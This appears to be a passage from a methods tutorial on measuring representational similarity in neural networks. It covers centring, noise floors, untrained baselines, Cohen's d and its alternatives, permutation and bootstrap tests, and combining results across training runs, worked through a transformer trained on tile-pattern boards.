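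Subtracting a baseline removes the amount common to all pairs, but it doesn't restore the differences between them. If a common direction accounts for a share m of the vectors' squared length, it multiplies every difference between cosines by 1 − m. In the example above, m is 100/113, so a difference of 0.54 shrinks to 0.06.

*Centring* deals with both effects. The researcher subtracts the average activation at a stage from every activation there, then computes the cosines. In the example, this removes the third entry and gives 0.80 for the same-object pair and −0.91 for the same-token pair. The gap between the two cosines is wider than the original 0.54 because the three vectors also had a large first entry in common. Centring only three vectors also forces some of the cosines to be negative, but this constraint mostly disappears with thousands of activations.

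The problem persists in newer models. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) reports average cosines of 0.81 and 0.91 between unrelated words in two image generators that use Qwen3 language models to encode their prompts. The activations share one dominant direction, which the image generators amplify. Vectors trained for a high uncentred cosine with a target word turned towards this shared direction, which raised their cosine with every word. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), centring reduced the average cosine between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002 in the language model Pythia-160m and from 0.298 to about zero in the vision model DINOv2.

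Centring often makes similarities easier to interpret. In *From Associations to Activations* (2026), a set of predictors explained 49% of the variance in similarities between words before centring and 57% after. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) centre before computing every measure they report.

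*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which compares a language model's activations for demographic groups with survey data, provides a counterexample. Centring raised the correlation from 0.185 to 0.301 over all pairs of groups, but lowered it within each of the three types of group tested, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375. The study kept the uncentred activations because its analysis depended on comparisons within types.

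For the comparison of same-object and same-token pairs, the average subtracted from the activations should cover only visible object tiles. On a board of 64 tiles, 55 are background, so the average over all tiles lies close to the background activations. Subtracting it would leave every object tile pointing away from the background, which alone would make object tiles look alike. Subtracting a separate average for each token would remove most of what same-token pairs have in common and decide the comparison in favour of objects.

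Centring also does not correct for units that vary far more than the rest. Suppose one unit has a standard deviation of 10 and the other 63 have a standard deviation of 1. The large unit then supplies 100/163, or 61%, of the average squared length, so the cosine mostly reflects whether two activations have the same sign on that unit. Scott and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few such "rogue dimensions" dominated the cosines between language model activations. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation gives all units equal weight, including those that carry only noise. If this step changes the result a lot, a few units were responsible for the original result.

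### How high a cosine can go

Sampling error can keep a cosine below 1 even when two directions are really the same. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, studied this for the direction from a language model's average activation on harmless prompts to its average on harmful ones. Estimates of this direction from two separate halves of the data have an expected cosine of about

1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

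Here n is the number of prompts of each kind, d is the number of units, and ρ is the distance between the true averages, measured in standard deviations of a single unit. In a Qwen model with 1,536 units and 256 prompts of each kind, agreement between the two halves ranged from 0.978 to 0.994 across layers. Varshney calls this value the noise floor.

An earlier study reported a cosine of 0.996 between such directions before and after compressing a model. Varshney notes that this doesn't show that the direction survived, because the study did not report how many prompts it used. In a Qwen model compressed to 4 bits per weight, the direction had a cosine of 0.965 with the original. Directions computed from two halves of the data in the compressed model had a cosine of 0.980 with each other. The difference of 0.015 is larger than twice the spread of the second cosine, which was about 0.010,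 so the direction changed by more than sampling error would explain.

The formula applies to averages, not to pairs of single activations. Single activations have no estimation error of this kind, because a network with fixed weights computes the same vector every time it receives the same board. The noise floor matters if a researcher averages the activations for each object and compares the averages, because those cosines depend on how many activations were averaged.

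Single activations also need an upper reference. Pairs of recordings from the same slot on different boards provide one, because they share the object, token and place and differ only in their surroundings. If these pairs have an average cosine of 0.7, then 0.6 for same-object pairs is nearly as high as one could expect. If they average 0.99, then 0.6 means that the token or the place makes a considerable difference.

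### The untrained network

Attention computes weighted averages over the board, and averaging alone can make activations more similar. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models each activation as a common vector plus independent noise. If c is the noise's average squared length divided by that of the common vector, two averages of n activations have an expected cosine of about 1/(1 + c/n). With c = 4, this is 0.2 for single activations, 0.69 for averages of nine, and 0.94 for averages of 64. Attention updates can therefore have higher cosines than running sums even in an untrained network, which is one reason to compare each stage with its own baseline.

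This effect raises the cosines of all pairs. Averaging can also raise them more for same-object pairs. In an untrained network the attention scores are usually close to zero, so each tile receives nearly the same mixture of the whole board. Two boards with the same object share more tokens than two boards with different objects, so their mixtures are slightly more alike.

We can estimate the difference by assuming that attention is even and that all embeddings are perpendicular and equally long. With a quarter of the tiles hidden and different backgrounds on the two boards, the updates have a cosine of about 0.135 for same-object pairs and 0.133 for same-token pairs. Most of this similarity comes from the hidden tiles, which all have the unknown token. With matching backgrounds, the values are 0.999 and 0.997. A gap of 0.002 is negligible, but the cosines for matching backgrounds also vary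 very little, so the gap could look large relative to their spread.

The effect grows quickly if attention is local. If each object tile averaged only the nine tiles of its object, and none were hidden, same-object pairs would have a cosine of 1 and same-token pairs a cosine of about 0.55. The network would need to distinguish the object's tiles from the background but would not need to have learned any of the ten patterns.

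The basic control is to repeat the analysis on a network of the same design with random weights. It should use the same boards, the same pairs and the same procedure for choosing units, so that the baseline includes any advantage the selection gives to objects. Subtracting the untrained result from the trained one gives the effect of training. The initial weights from each training run are the natural choice, since they differ from the final ones only through training.

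Random weights are a lenient control, because attention may become local early in training, before the network distinguishes any patterns. A stricter control could follow Adler and colleagues, who replaced the attention of language models with a fixed version, in which the weight one token gives another is its average over a large collection of text. In three Pythia models, this left prediction error unchanged early in training, but began to increase it around the time the models started to pick up patterns within the current text. Replacing the board network's attention with weights averaged by token and by the distance between tiles would show how much grouping by object arises without attention weights specific to each board.

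Ferry and colleagues report neither control, which also affects how to interpret one of their probe results. Their probe identified a visible tile's object almost perfectly from the first attention update onward. But even if attention averaged equally over the board, the update would reflect how many of each object token are visible, and ten random patterns will rarely have the same counts. A probe might therefore do well on the first attention update of an untrained network.

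## Expressing the contrast as an effect size

At each stage, the comparison produces two large sets of cosines, one from same-object pairs and one from same-token pairs. Cohen's d reduces them to a single number, the difference between the two means in units of standard deviation. Ferry and colleagues used it to summarise their comparison at each of twelve stages.

### Computing d

The formula is:

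d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

s = √( ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) )

M₁, s₁ and n₁ are the mean, standard deviation and number of same-object cosines, and M₂, s₂ and n₂ are the same quantities for the same-token cosines. The divisor s is the *pooled standard deviation*, a kind of average of the two spreads that gives more weight to the larger group. Because the same-token mean is subtracted from the same-object mean, d is positive when same-object pairs are more similar on average and negative when same-token pairs are. Some texts give only the absolute value of d, so a report should always state the order of subtraction.

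In an invented example, same-object cosines have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and same-token cosines have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25. If the groups are the same size, the pooled standard deviation is √((0.20² + 0.25²)/2), or about 0.226. The means differ by 0.30, so d is 0.30/0.226, or about 1.33.

A more intuitive version of the same result is the chance that a randomly chosen same-object pair is more similar than a randomly chosen same-token pair. If both sets of cosines are roughly normal, the same-object cosine minus the same-token cosine has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of √(0.20² + 0.25²), or about 0.32. Zero is then 0.94 standard deviations below the mean, so the same-object pair is more similar about 83% of the time. For groups of equal size, the general formula is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

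Psychologists call this probability the common language effect size. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) describes a calculation that halves the sum of the two variances before taking the square root. That would give 0.91 here, which is too high.

### Why a p-value is not enough

A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* (Glaser, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a p-value can indicate that an effect is present but not how large it is. With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant.

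The 1,000 boards from the previous section give about 1.8 million same-object pairs and 2 million same-token pairs. In a standard t-test, t equals d divided by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), so here t is about 970 times d. A d of 0.01 would produce a t of 9.7 and a p-value below 10⁻²⁰, but a random same-object pair would be more similar than a random same-token pair only 50.3% of the time.

The p-value would also be wrong, because the test requires independent observations and the pairs overlap. An object that appears on 100 boards has 900 tiles, counting the hidden ones, and these form 900 × 899 / 2 = 404,550 pairs. Each tile's activation belongs to 899 of them. If one board produces unusual activations, its nine tiles affect 9 × 891 = 8,019 pairs with tiles on the other boards. Leaving out the hidden tiles would reduce these numbers, but the pairs would still overlap.

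Confidence intervals for d have the same problem. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a study of whether language models can control their own activations, uses the standard formula for the standard error:

SE = √( (n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₂)) )

The 95% interval is d ± 1.96 SE. In that study, n counts sentences. If we enter the numbers of pairs from the boards, the interval around 1.33 is ±0.002. With ten observations in each group, one per object, it would be ±0.97. The second interval is probably too wide, since averages for whole objects vary less than single pairs do, but the first is far too narrow. We can still use d to describe the size of the difference, as long as we estimate its uncertainty with a method that treats tiles, boards or objects as the units.

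### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test compares the observed result with the results after randomly shuffling the labels. The choice of which labels to shuffle matters because if we randomly relabelled individual pairs as "same-object" or "same-token", we would again treat millions of overlapping pairs as independent.

Neuroscientists solved this problem by shuffling the items that make up the pairs. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* compares people's judgements of how similar objects are with similarities in brain activity. Each similarity depends on two images, and each image affects every pair it belongs to. The researchers therefore shuffled the image labels 10,000 times and recalculated the correlation each time. Shuffling the labels moves whole rows and columns of the similarity table together, so pairs that shared an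 image still share one.

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) applies the same kind of test, a Mantel test, to language models' activations for numbers, with 10,000 shuffles per layer. It also corrects for the number of layers tested. A correction is necessary for the boards too, because testing twelve stages at a 5% threshold would produce 0.6 false positives on average if no stage grouped by object.

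For the boards, we average the cosines for each pair of slots, which gives a 90 by 90 table. For each token, we then shuffle the object labels among the slots that hold it. If tile 3 fills nine slots, for example, those nine slots exchange object labels. Each object therefore keeps its mixture of tokens, and each slot keeps all its recordings. After each shuffle, we recalculate the difference between the same-object and same-token means. The p-value is the share of results, including the original, that are at least as high as the original.

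This procedure tests whether the object has any effect on similarity, not whether its effect is larger than the token's. Suppose that in the invented example, pairs that share neither object nor token have a mean cosine of 0.10. Sharing an object adds 0.45 and sharing a token adds 0.15. Shuffling the objects removes the object effect but keeps the token effect, so the shuffled differences centre on about −0.15 instead of zero. A stage with a true difference of −0.05 could therefore pass the test easily even though the token matters more there. To show that the object matters more, we need a confidence interval for the difference that lies entirely above zero.

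### Resampling boards and objects

The bootstrap provides such an interval. It resamples the data with replacement many times and measures how much the result varies. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) develops versions for tables of pairwise similarities. These versions resample whole experimental conditions, such as images, instead of pairs. When the same condition is drawn twice, they leave out its comparison with itself.

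We draw 1,000 boards with replacement from the original 1,000, take all the tiles of each, and recalculate d. We don't pair a board with its own copy, because each tile would have a cosine of exactly 1 with itself. We repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the d values as the interval.

That interval covers the uncertainty from the choice of boards, with the ten objects held fixed. To include the uncertainty from the choice of objects, we draw ten objects with replacement, each with all its boards, and don't count two copies of an object as different objects. An average draw contains only 6.5 distinct objects, so the interval will be rough. The network learned only these ten patterns, so training more networks on new patterns is a better test of whether the result is general.

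Resampling only objects, with their boards attached, avoids counting the noise from the boards more than once. The differences between the sampled objects already contain that noise, so resampling the boards as well would add it again. Schütt and colleagues found a similar error with subjects and conditions. They showed that resampling both at the same time counts the measurement noise three times, which makes the intervals too wide, and they derived a correction. Their formula does not apply directly here because it is for designs in which every subject can see every condition, whereas each of our boards belongs to one object.

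### Where d misleads

A small spread can make d large even when the means hardly differ. If the means are 0.52 and 0.50 and both standard deviations are 0.01, d is 2. In the invented example, d is only 1.33, although the means differ by 0.30.

Using d can also make large gaps look exaggerated. With means of 0.85 and 0.15 and standard deviations of 0.10, d has a magnitude of 7. This gap is a little over twice the one in the invented example, but d is more than five times as large.

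At the starting embeddings, visible same-token pairs all have a cosine of 1, so they have no spread. If the embeddings point in random directions, same-object pairs average zero with a standard deviation of about 0.125. This gives a d of about −11 before the network has computed anything, and including this point on a chart may make the later differences hard to see.

In *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) analysed a similar effect size in the Word Embedding Association Test, which measures, for example, whether one set of words has higher cosines with male terms and another with female terms. They showed that reducing the variance raises the effect size without changing whether the two sets of words are separable.

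Their effect size uses a different divisor, the standard deviation of both groups taken together. That spread includes the gap between the groups, so the value can never go beyond ±2. For equally large groups, a d of 7 would become 1.92 on this scale, and a d of 1.33 would become 1.10. Values from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same divisor.

Cosines are also bounded between −1 and 1, which makes their distributions skewed near those limits. A normal distribution with a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.10 would put about 7% of its values above 1, so cosines with that mean and standard deviation must have a different distribution, usually one with a longer lower tail.

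Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, tested how much skew matters by simulating pairs of samples. They varied the mean, spread and skew of the second group and drew 2,000 pairs for each condition and sample size. Cohen's d estimated the standardised difference between means well throughout. But when they used d to calculate how much the two distributions overlap, the result was biased when one group had five times the spread of the other. So d remains usable for skewed cosines, but the probability of 0.83 should come from counting pairs instead of from the formula.

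### "Small", "medium" and "large"

Researchers often call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, following the psychologist Jacob Cohen. Lakens calls these values arbitrary and notes that an intervention that reliably reduced suicide rates would matter even with a d of 0.1. Glaser and colleagues say that the labels have no empirical basis and that Cohen meant them as a last resort for planning studies without earlier estimates.

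Typical values also differ between fields. Glaser and colleagues cite benchmarks of 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65 for social psychology, and calculate 0.06, 0.23 and 0.50 from 182 effects in studies of the hormone oxytocin. These numbers describe differences between people, whose spread is unrelated to the spread of cosines in a network. For the boards, it is more useful to compare d with its values at other stages of the same network and at the same stage of an untrained network.

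### Reporting both means

Like the plain difference between the means, d is near zero both when the two groupings are equally strong and when neither exists, so we again need the mean for pairs that share neither object nor token. It also shows how much the token matters when d is large. In the following cases, the standard deviations are those of the invented example:

| Mean for pairs sharing neither | Same-object mean | Same-token mean | Added by object | Added by token | d |
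|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A report should therefore give all three means with their standard deviations, alongside d.

An overall d of zero can also hide opposite effects. Schröder and colleagues proved that the effect size in the word test can be zero even when individual words have clear associations. On the boards, tiles in five objects could group strongly by object while tiles in the other five still resemble tiles with the same token elsewhere. Calculating d separately for each object would reveal this.

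### Alternatives to d

*Hedges' g* corrects d for a bias in small samples by multiplying it by 1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₂) − 9). For two groups of ten, this factor is 0.96, which reduces a d of 1.33 to a g of 1.27. For millions of pairs, the factor is practically 1, so g and d are practically the same.

*Glass's delta* divides by the standard deviation of only one group. *Standardized mean differences in meta‐analysis* explains that in medical trials, a treatment may change how much patients vary, and that change should not affect the divisor. Lakens recommends it when the two standard deviations differ substantially. In the invented example, dividing by the same-token standard deviation gives 1.20, and dividing by the same-object one gives 1.50. The standard deviation of the pairs that share neither object nor token could be a more neutral divisor.

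Other measures use only the order of the cosines. The *AUC*, or area under the curve, is the share of all comparisons in which the same-object pair is more similar than the same-token pair, with ties counting half. This is the same probability as the 0.83 above, but counted directly, without assuming normal distributions. *Cliff's delta* is the share of comparisons in which the same-object pair is more similar minus the share in which it is less similar, which equals 2 × AUC − 1. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero when the two shares are equal. Comparing each of the 1.8 million pairs of one kind with each of the 2 million of the other would take 3.6 trillion comparisons, but sorting all 3.8 million cosines once is enough to calculate both measures.

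Three invented cases show how the measures differ. In the last one, 10% of same-object pairs have a cosine of 1 and the rest have 0.20, while all same-token pairs have 0.25:

| | Means 0.55 and 0.25, wide spread | Means 0.52 and 0.50, narrow spread | A few very similar same-object pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Cohen's d | 1.33 | 2.00 | 0.18 |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
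| Cliff's delta | 0.65 | 0.84 | −0.80 |

In the last case, d is positive because a few pairs pull up the mean, although the same-object pair is less similar in 90% of comparisons. The AUC is the better summary of typical pairs. But like d, it increases when the spread is narrow, so it is higher in the middle column than in the first. It also cannot rise above 1, so it does not measure any further separation once the distributions no longer overlap. The means are still needed alongside all of these measures.

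### When a large d comes from a few words

Even a well-estimated d does not show what causes the difference between two groups. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where this matters. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an activation into a few active *features* out of the thousands it has learned. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something recognisable, and several earlier studies looked for "reasoning features" by comparing texts with and without step-by-step reasoning.

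Ma and colleagues took 1,000 texts from each of two collections of reasoning and 1,000 ordinary web texts, and cut them to 64 tokens. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each text, then calculated d between the reasoning and ordinary texts. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning collection, they kept the 100 features with the highest d. In the 14 combinations in the main experiments, the mean d of these 100 features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043.

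Picking the best 100 of 16,384 features, or of 65,536 in one model, inflates their d somewhat, but not enough to explain these values, so the features do respond differently to the two kinds of text. With 1,000 independent texts per group, the standard error is about 0.045. If none of the features responded differently, the largest d among that many would typically be only about 0.2.

The next experiment tested whether individual words were responsible. Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted some of them into the ordinary texts, typically three in a text of 64 tokens. They calculated a second d, between the altered and the original texts. Between 45% and 90% of the features in each combination responded, with a d of at least 0.2 and a statistically significant difference. The researchers tried several ways of inserting tokens and used the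 strongest result for each feature, which raises these percentages somewhat. But the average effects were large, with a mean d between 0.521 and 1.471.

For each feature that did not respond to inserted tokens, a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what the feature detected. It then wrote texts that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and reworded reasoning texts so that they should not activate it. None of the 248 features tested this way met the study's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or to a formal academic style.

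The criteria were so strict that a feature that tracked reasoning imperfectly would also have failed. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning could be spread over many features, which their single-feature tests would miss.

The researchers repeated the procedure for one model and layer with features ranked by a different effect size, AUC, but this did not help. Inserted tokens activated 95 of the top 100 features, and none of the other five passed the final test. These 100 features had a mean d of 0.83 and a mean AUC of 0.667. The conversion formula that assumes normal distributions would turn a d of 0.83 into an AUC of 0.72, so it overstates how well these features separate the texts.

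The reasoning texts and the ordinary texts contained different words, so a feature that detected only one word could have a large d. On the boards, a unit that responds only to tile 3 lowers d by making same-token pairs more alike, so such token cues cannot produce a positive result. A positive result can still come from other things that tiles of the same object share, such as their neighbours.

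## Combining results from several training runs

The calculations so far describe one trained network. Training the same design again from different starting weights produces a different network, in which d may be larger, smaller or negative. A *run* is one network trained from its own random starting weights. Ferry and colleagues also give each run its own dataset, with ten newly drawn patterns.

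### Why the run is the unit

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between a trained model and the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, the training data and how the weights are initialized. We can learn more about one model by measuring more boards and more pairs. But a claim that transformers trained on this task group tiles by object is about the procedure, and a single network gives us only one observation of the procedure, even if we compute millions of cosines from that network.

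Networks that perform equally well can differ considerably inside. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. Their accuracies ranged from 84.4% to 85.9%. For each network, they measured the distances between its activations for 1,000 images, then compared these distances across networks. In the final layer, two networks' distances shared only 44% of their variance on average. When they first averaged the activations within each of ten image categories, the distances between those averages shared 88%. Since d also compares averages, it may vary less between runs than single cosines do, but checking this requires several runs.

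An interval from one network leaves out the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) notes that the error bar researchers usually quote for a benchmark score also omits this variation, which was roughly twice as large as the error bar in that study.

### Separating the start from the dataset

Because Ferry and colleagues change the starting weights and the patterns together, their runs can't show which of the two causes a difference. A *crossed* design trains every start on every dataset. Here is the smallest version, with invented values of d:

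| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start 1 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Start 2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |

With only the top left and bottom right networks, we would see d fall from 3.0 to 0.4 without knowing why. Comparing all four networks shows that the dataset accounts for nearly all of the fall.

With more starts and datasets, we can estimate how much each contributes:

d = overall mean + start effect + dataset effect + interaction + noise

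The interaction accounts for starts that suit some datasets better than others. To distinguish it from noise, we have to train each combination of start and dataset more than once, for example with the boards in a different order.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) uses a model of this form for agents that play a small grid game. The training seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) replaces the start, and the game's maps replace the datasets. But each agent plays every map, whereas each of our networks trains on one dataset.

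Crossing has a cost. Suppose that d has a variance of 0.8 between datasets, 0.1 between starts and 0.1 from everything else, and that we can afford 25 networks:

| Design | Standard error of the mean d |
|---|---|
| A new start and a new dataset for each network | 0.20 |
| Five starts crossed with five datasets | 0.43 |
| 25 starts on one dataset | 0.90 |

Changing both at once, as Ferry and colleagues did, is therefore the best way to estimate the average, though it can't explain the variation. The last design is also misleading, because the standard error calculated from the spread between its 25 networks would be only 0.09. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) shows the same problem with repeated training on one fixed split of the data into training and test sets. All the runs share the error from that split, so adding more runs doesn't remove it.

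Two studies give some indication of which source is larger. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that test scores varied much less with starting weights than with the choice of training and test data. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared language models that differed only in their starting weights with models that differed only in the order of their training data. The order may have had somewhat more effect on which kinds of text contributed most to learning. Neither study measured grouping by object, and a new set of patterns changes the training data more than a new order does.

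### The aggregated figure of 2023

In a supplementary figure, Ferry and colleagues plot Cohen's d at each stage, comparing same-object pairs with same-token pairs, using data "aggregated across runs". They describe the result as consistent from run to run.

Neither the caption nor the text gives the values of d, the number of runs or the aggregation method. A second panel plots probe accuracy separately for three runs, but the curve for d may not come from the same three. The aggregation method matters because two reasonable methods can give different answers.

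### Averaging d or pooling the pairs

We can calculate d within each run and average the results, or put the pairs from all runs together and calculate d once. Suppose that two runs supply equal numbers of pairs and that every group of cosines has a standard deviation of 0.10 within its run:

| | Same-object mean | Same-token mean | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| Run B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
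| Average of the two runs | 0.55 | 0.375 | 1.75 |
| All pairs pooled | 0.55 | 0.375 | 1.48 |

The difference between the means is 0.175 either way. But the two runs have different means, so pooling them raises the standard deviation to √(0.10² + 0.05²), or 0.112, for same-object cosines and to √(0.10² + 0.075²), or 0.125, for same-token cosines. This raises the divisor to about 0.119 and lowers d to 1.48.

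Pooling can also create an effect that is absent from every individual run. Suppose both kinds of pair average 0.80 in one run and 0.20 in another, so d is zero in each. If the first run supplies half of the same-object pairs but 40% of the same-token pairs, the pooled means are 0.50 and 0.44, and d is about 0.19. The boards would rarely be this unbalanced, because the number of same-token slot pairs in a dataset has an expected value of 364.5 and a standard deviation of about 18, or 5%.

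Calculating d within each run avoids both problems and gives every run equal weight. But a run with an unusually narrow spread can dominate the average d, so the average difference in means should be reported alongside it.

### How little three runs establish

Suppose that three runs have d values of 3.0, 0.5 and 1.6. Their mean is 1.7 and their standard deviation is 1.25, so the standard error is 1.25/√3, or 0.72. With three runs, a 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors to each side, instead of the usual 1.96, because three values are a poor guide to how much runs vary. The interval is from about −1.4 to 4.8. More runs with the same mean and standard deviation would narrow it quickly:

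| Runs | 95% interval for the mean d |
|---|---|
| 3 | −1.4 to 4.8 |
| 5 | 0.1 to 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.8 to 2.6 |
| 20 | 1.1 to 2.3 |

All three values are positive, but this adds little to the evidence from the interval. Three runs would agree in sign a quarter of the time even if positive and negative values were equally likely. With six runs, the chance falls to about 3%.

Reveron-Fonseca gives a formula for the number of runs needed. For an 80% chance of a significant result, we need about 7.85 × V/δ² runs, where V is the variance between runs and δ is the effect we want to detect. With the variance above (1.57), detecting a true mean d of 1 takes 13 runs.

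It also helps to keep d as a number instead of turning each run into a yes or no. Reveron-Fonseca found that about ten seeds per type of agent were enough to detect a 10-point gap in final success. Classifying each agent by whether it had "acquired" the task would have taken about a hundred, because 76% of the variation in that classification between seeds was evaluation noise.

But more training runs can't correct a confound. In the same study, agents with memory beat agents without it by 25 percentage points. That gap was reproducible, but an agent without memory came within 3.3 points once it was the same size and received the current time step as an input. Twenty training runs on the boards would likewise reproduce any similarity between representations that comes from shared neighbours.

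### The hierarchical bootstrap

Tiles belong to boards and boards belong to runs, so the data have several levels. Saravanan, Berman and Sober (2020), in *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience*, discuss the same structure in recordings of many neurons from each of a few animals. They quantify the problem with the *design effect*, the factor by which the variance of a mean exceeds its value for independent data:

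design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of measurements per animal, and ρ is the share of total variance that lies between animals. If differences between runs account for 10% of the variance in same-object cosines, three runs with 1.8 million pairs each estimate the mean only as precisely as 30 independent pairs would.

Ignoring the levels can make a nonsignificant result look significant. Saravanan and colleagues re-examined an experiment on whether songbirds that hear one syllable shifted in pitch change the pitch of some other syllables. When they treated every repetition of a syllable as independent, the p-value was about 10⁻¹²⁵. When they first averaged the repetitions of each syllable, it was 0.053, and the hierarchical bootstrap also found no significant change.

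The hierarchical bootstrap resamples the levels from the top down. For the boards, we draw runs with replacement, then draw boards with replacement within each chosen run, calculate d for each, and average. As before, we repeat this many times to get the interval. If every run has its own patterns, drawing a run also draws its patterns, so the interval covers both sources of variation.

Resampling boards as well as runs counts the boards' noise twice, as in the earlier case of objects and boards. When Saravanan and colleagues simulated animals that did not really differ, the error bars were about 1.4 (√2) times too wide. The extra width is negligible if runs differ much more than boards do, and we can avoid it by resampling only whole runs.

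By contrast, the bootstrap interval is too narrow when there are few runs. If we resample only the three runs above, the average can never go below 0.5 or above 3.0, and the 95% interval is exactly 0.5 to 3.0. This interval excludes zero, although the t-interval extends down to −1.4.

Runs that share a dataset can also share test boards, in which case the boards are not nested within runs. Sellam and colleagues developed the *Multi-Bootstrap* for this case. It resamples runs and test items separately, then evaluates every sampled run on the same sampled items. They used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, with 25 runs of each. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the runs, 0.053 when they resampled only the test items, and 0.132 when they resampled both.

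Comparisons between networks need similar care because pairs that share a network are not independent. Ten networks form 45 pairs, and each network belongs to nine of them. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, studied 110 ordered pairs drawn from 11 language models and resampled the models instead of the pairs, which made their intervals two to three times wider.

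### Mixed models

A *linear mixed model* describes the levels with an equation. For the cosines, it could be:

cosine = (b + bᵣ) + (g + gᵣ) × S + error

S is 1 for a same-object pair and 0 for a same-token pair. The average same-token cosine is b, and run r differs from it by bᵣ. The average gap between same-object and same-token cosines is g, and run r differs from it by gᵣ. The model treats these differences as random draws and estimates how much they vary.

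Leaving out gᵣ would be a serious mistake, because the model would assume that the gap is identical in every run and treat millions of pairs as evidence for its size. Even with gᵣ, the model assumes independent errors, which overlapping pairs don't have, so it is safer to calculate one d per run and model those values. If every run has its own start and dataset, this reduces to the mean and t-interval above. In a crossed design, the model can include random effects for start and dataset. *DECoVaC* (2019) proposes this combination of deliberately chosen seeds and a mixed model for machine learning experiments. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes random effects for language and run in a study of artificial languages.

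Mixed models also need more than a few runs. Saravanan and colleagues warn that the models' estimates can be unreliable with few groups and sensitive to the choice of random effects. In simulations with no real effect and one animal per condition, a mixed model gave a false positive 16% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and the bootstrap gave one around 80% of the time.

### Choosing the best stage

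The highest d among the twelve stages tends to overestimate the true mean at that stage. If the true mean were zero at all twelve, the highest of twelve independent estimates would average about 1.6 standard errors above zero, or a d of about 1.2 with the standard error of 0.72 from three runs. Neighbouring stages share much of their variation, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

Testing the same networks on new boards doesn't solve this, because a network that happens to group strongly at one stage will do so on new boards too. We need to choose the stage on some runs and measure d on others, or name the stage in advance. With ten runs, we can choose the stage on nine and measure d on the tenth, repeating until each run has been held out once. If we name the stage in advance, the last attention update is an obvious candidate after the 2023 results.

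In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) tracked how well cosine distances between uses of an ambiguous word, such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", predicted people's judgements of relatedness as language models trained. For each model, they picked the layer that predicted best at the end of training and measured that same layer at earlier points. Picking the best layer separately at each point gave curves of nearly the same shape, with correlations of 0.96 or higher. Both methods pick the layer with the highest score, however, so either can overstate how well the distances predict the judgements.

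### Lining up the layers

Layers in networks of different depths don't naturally correspond, so researchers usually match them by relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers. For example, layer 1 of a three-layer network matches layer 2 of a six-layer one. Attention updates should still be compared only with attention updates.

This convention doesn't hold for every network. Armstrong and colleagues took activations from halfway through ten of their models to find a direction that makes a model refuse requests, but in Qwen2.5-72B they found a working direction only three quarters of the way through. In Rivière and Trott's results, the best layer was the last one in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, but in the smallest Pythia model it was layer 3, which comes before the last.

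Even runs of the same design can differ in this way. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how models change during training, cites a finding by Rivière and Trott that the attention heads most responsible for telling word meanings apart are in different layers depending on the seed. Averaging can then produce a curve that matches none of the networks. If d reaches 3 at the second attention update in one run and at the third in another, and is zero elsewhere, the average has two peaks of 1.5.

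### Showing every run

For this reason, a chart should include a thin line for each run behind the average. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten runs at each of five model sizes. Training was mostly stable, and the linguistic information in the activations developed similarly across seeds. But two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden jumps in training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. If eight runs had a d of 2 and two failed runs had a d of −1, the mean of 1.4 would describe neither group.

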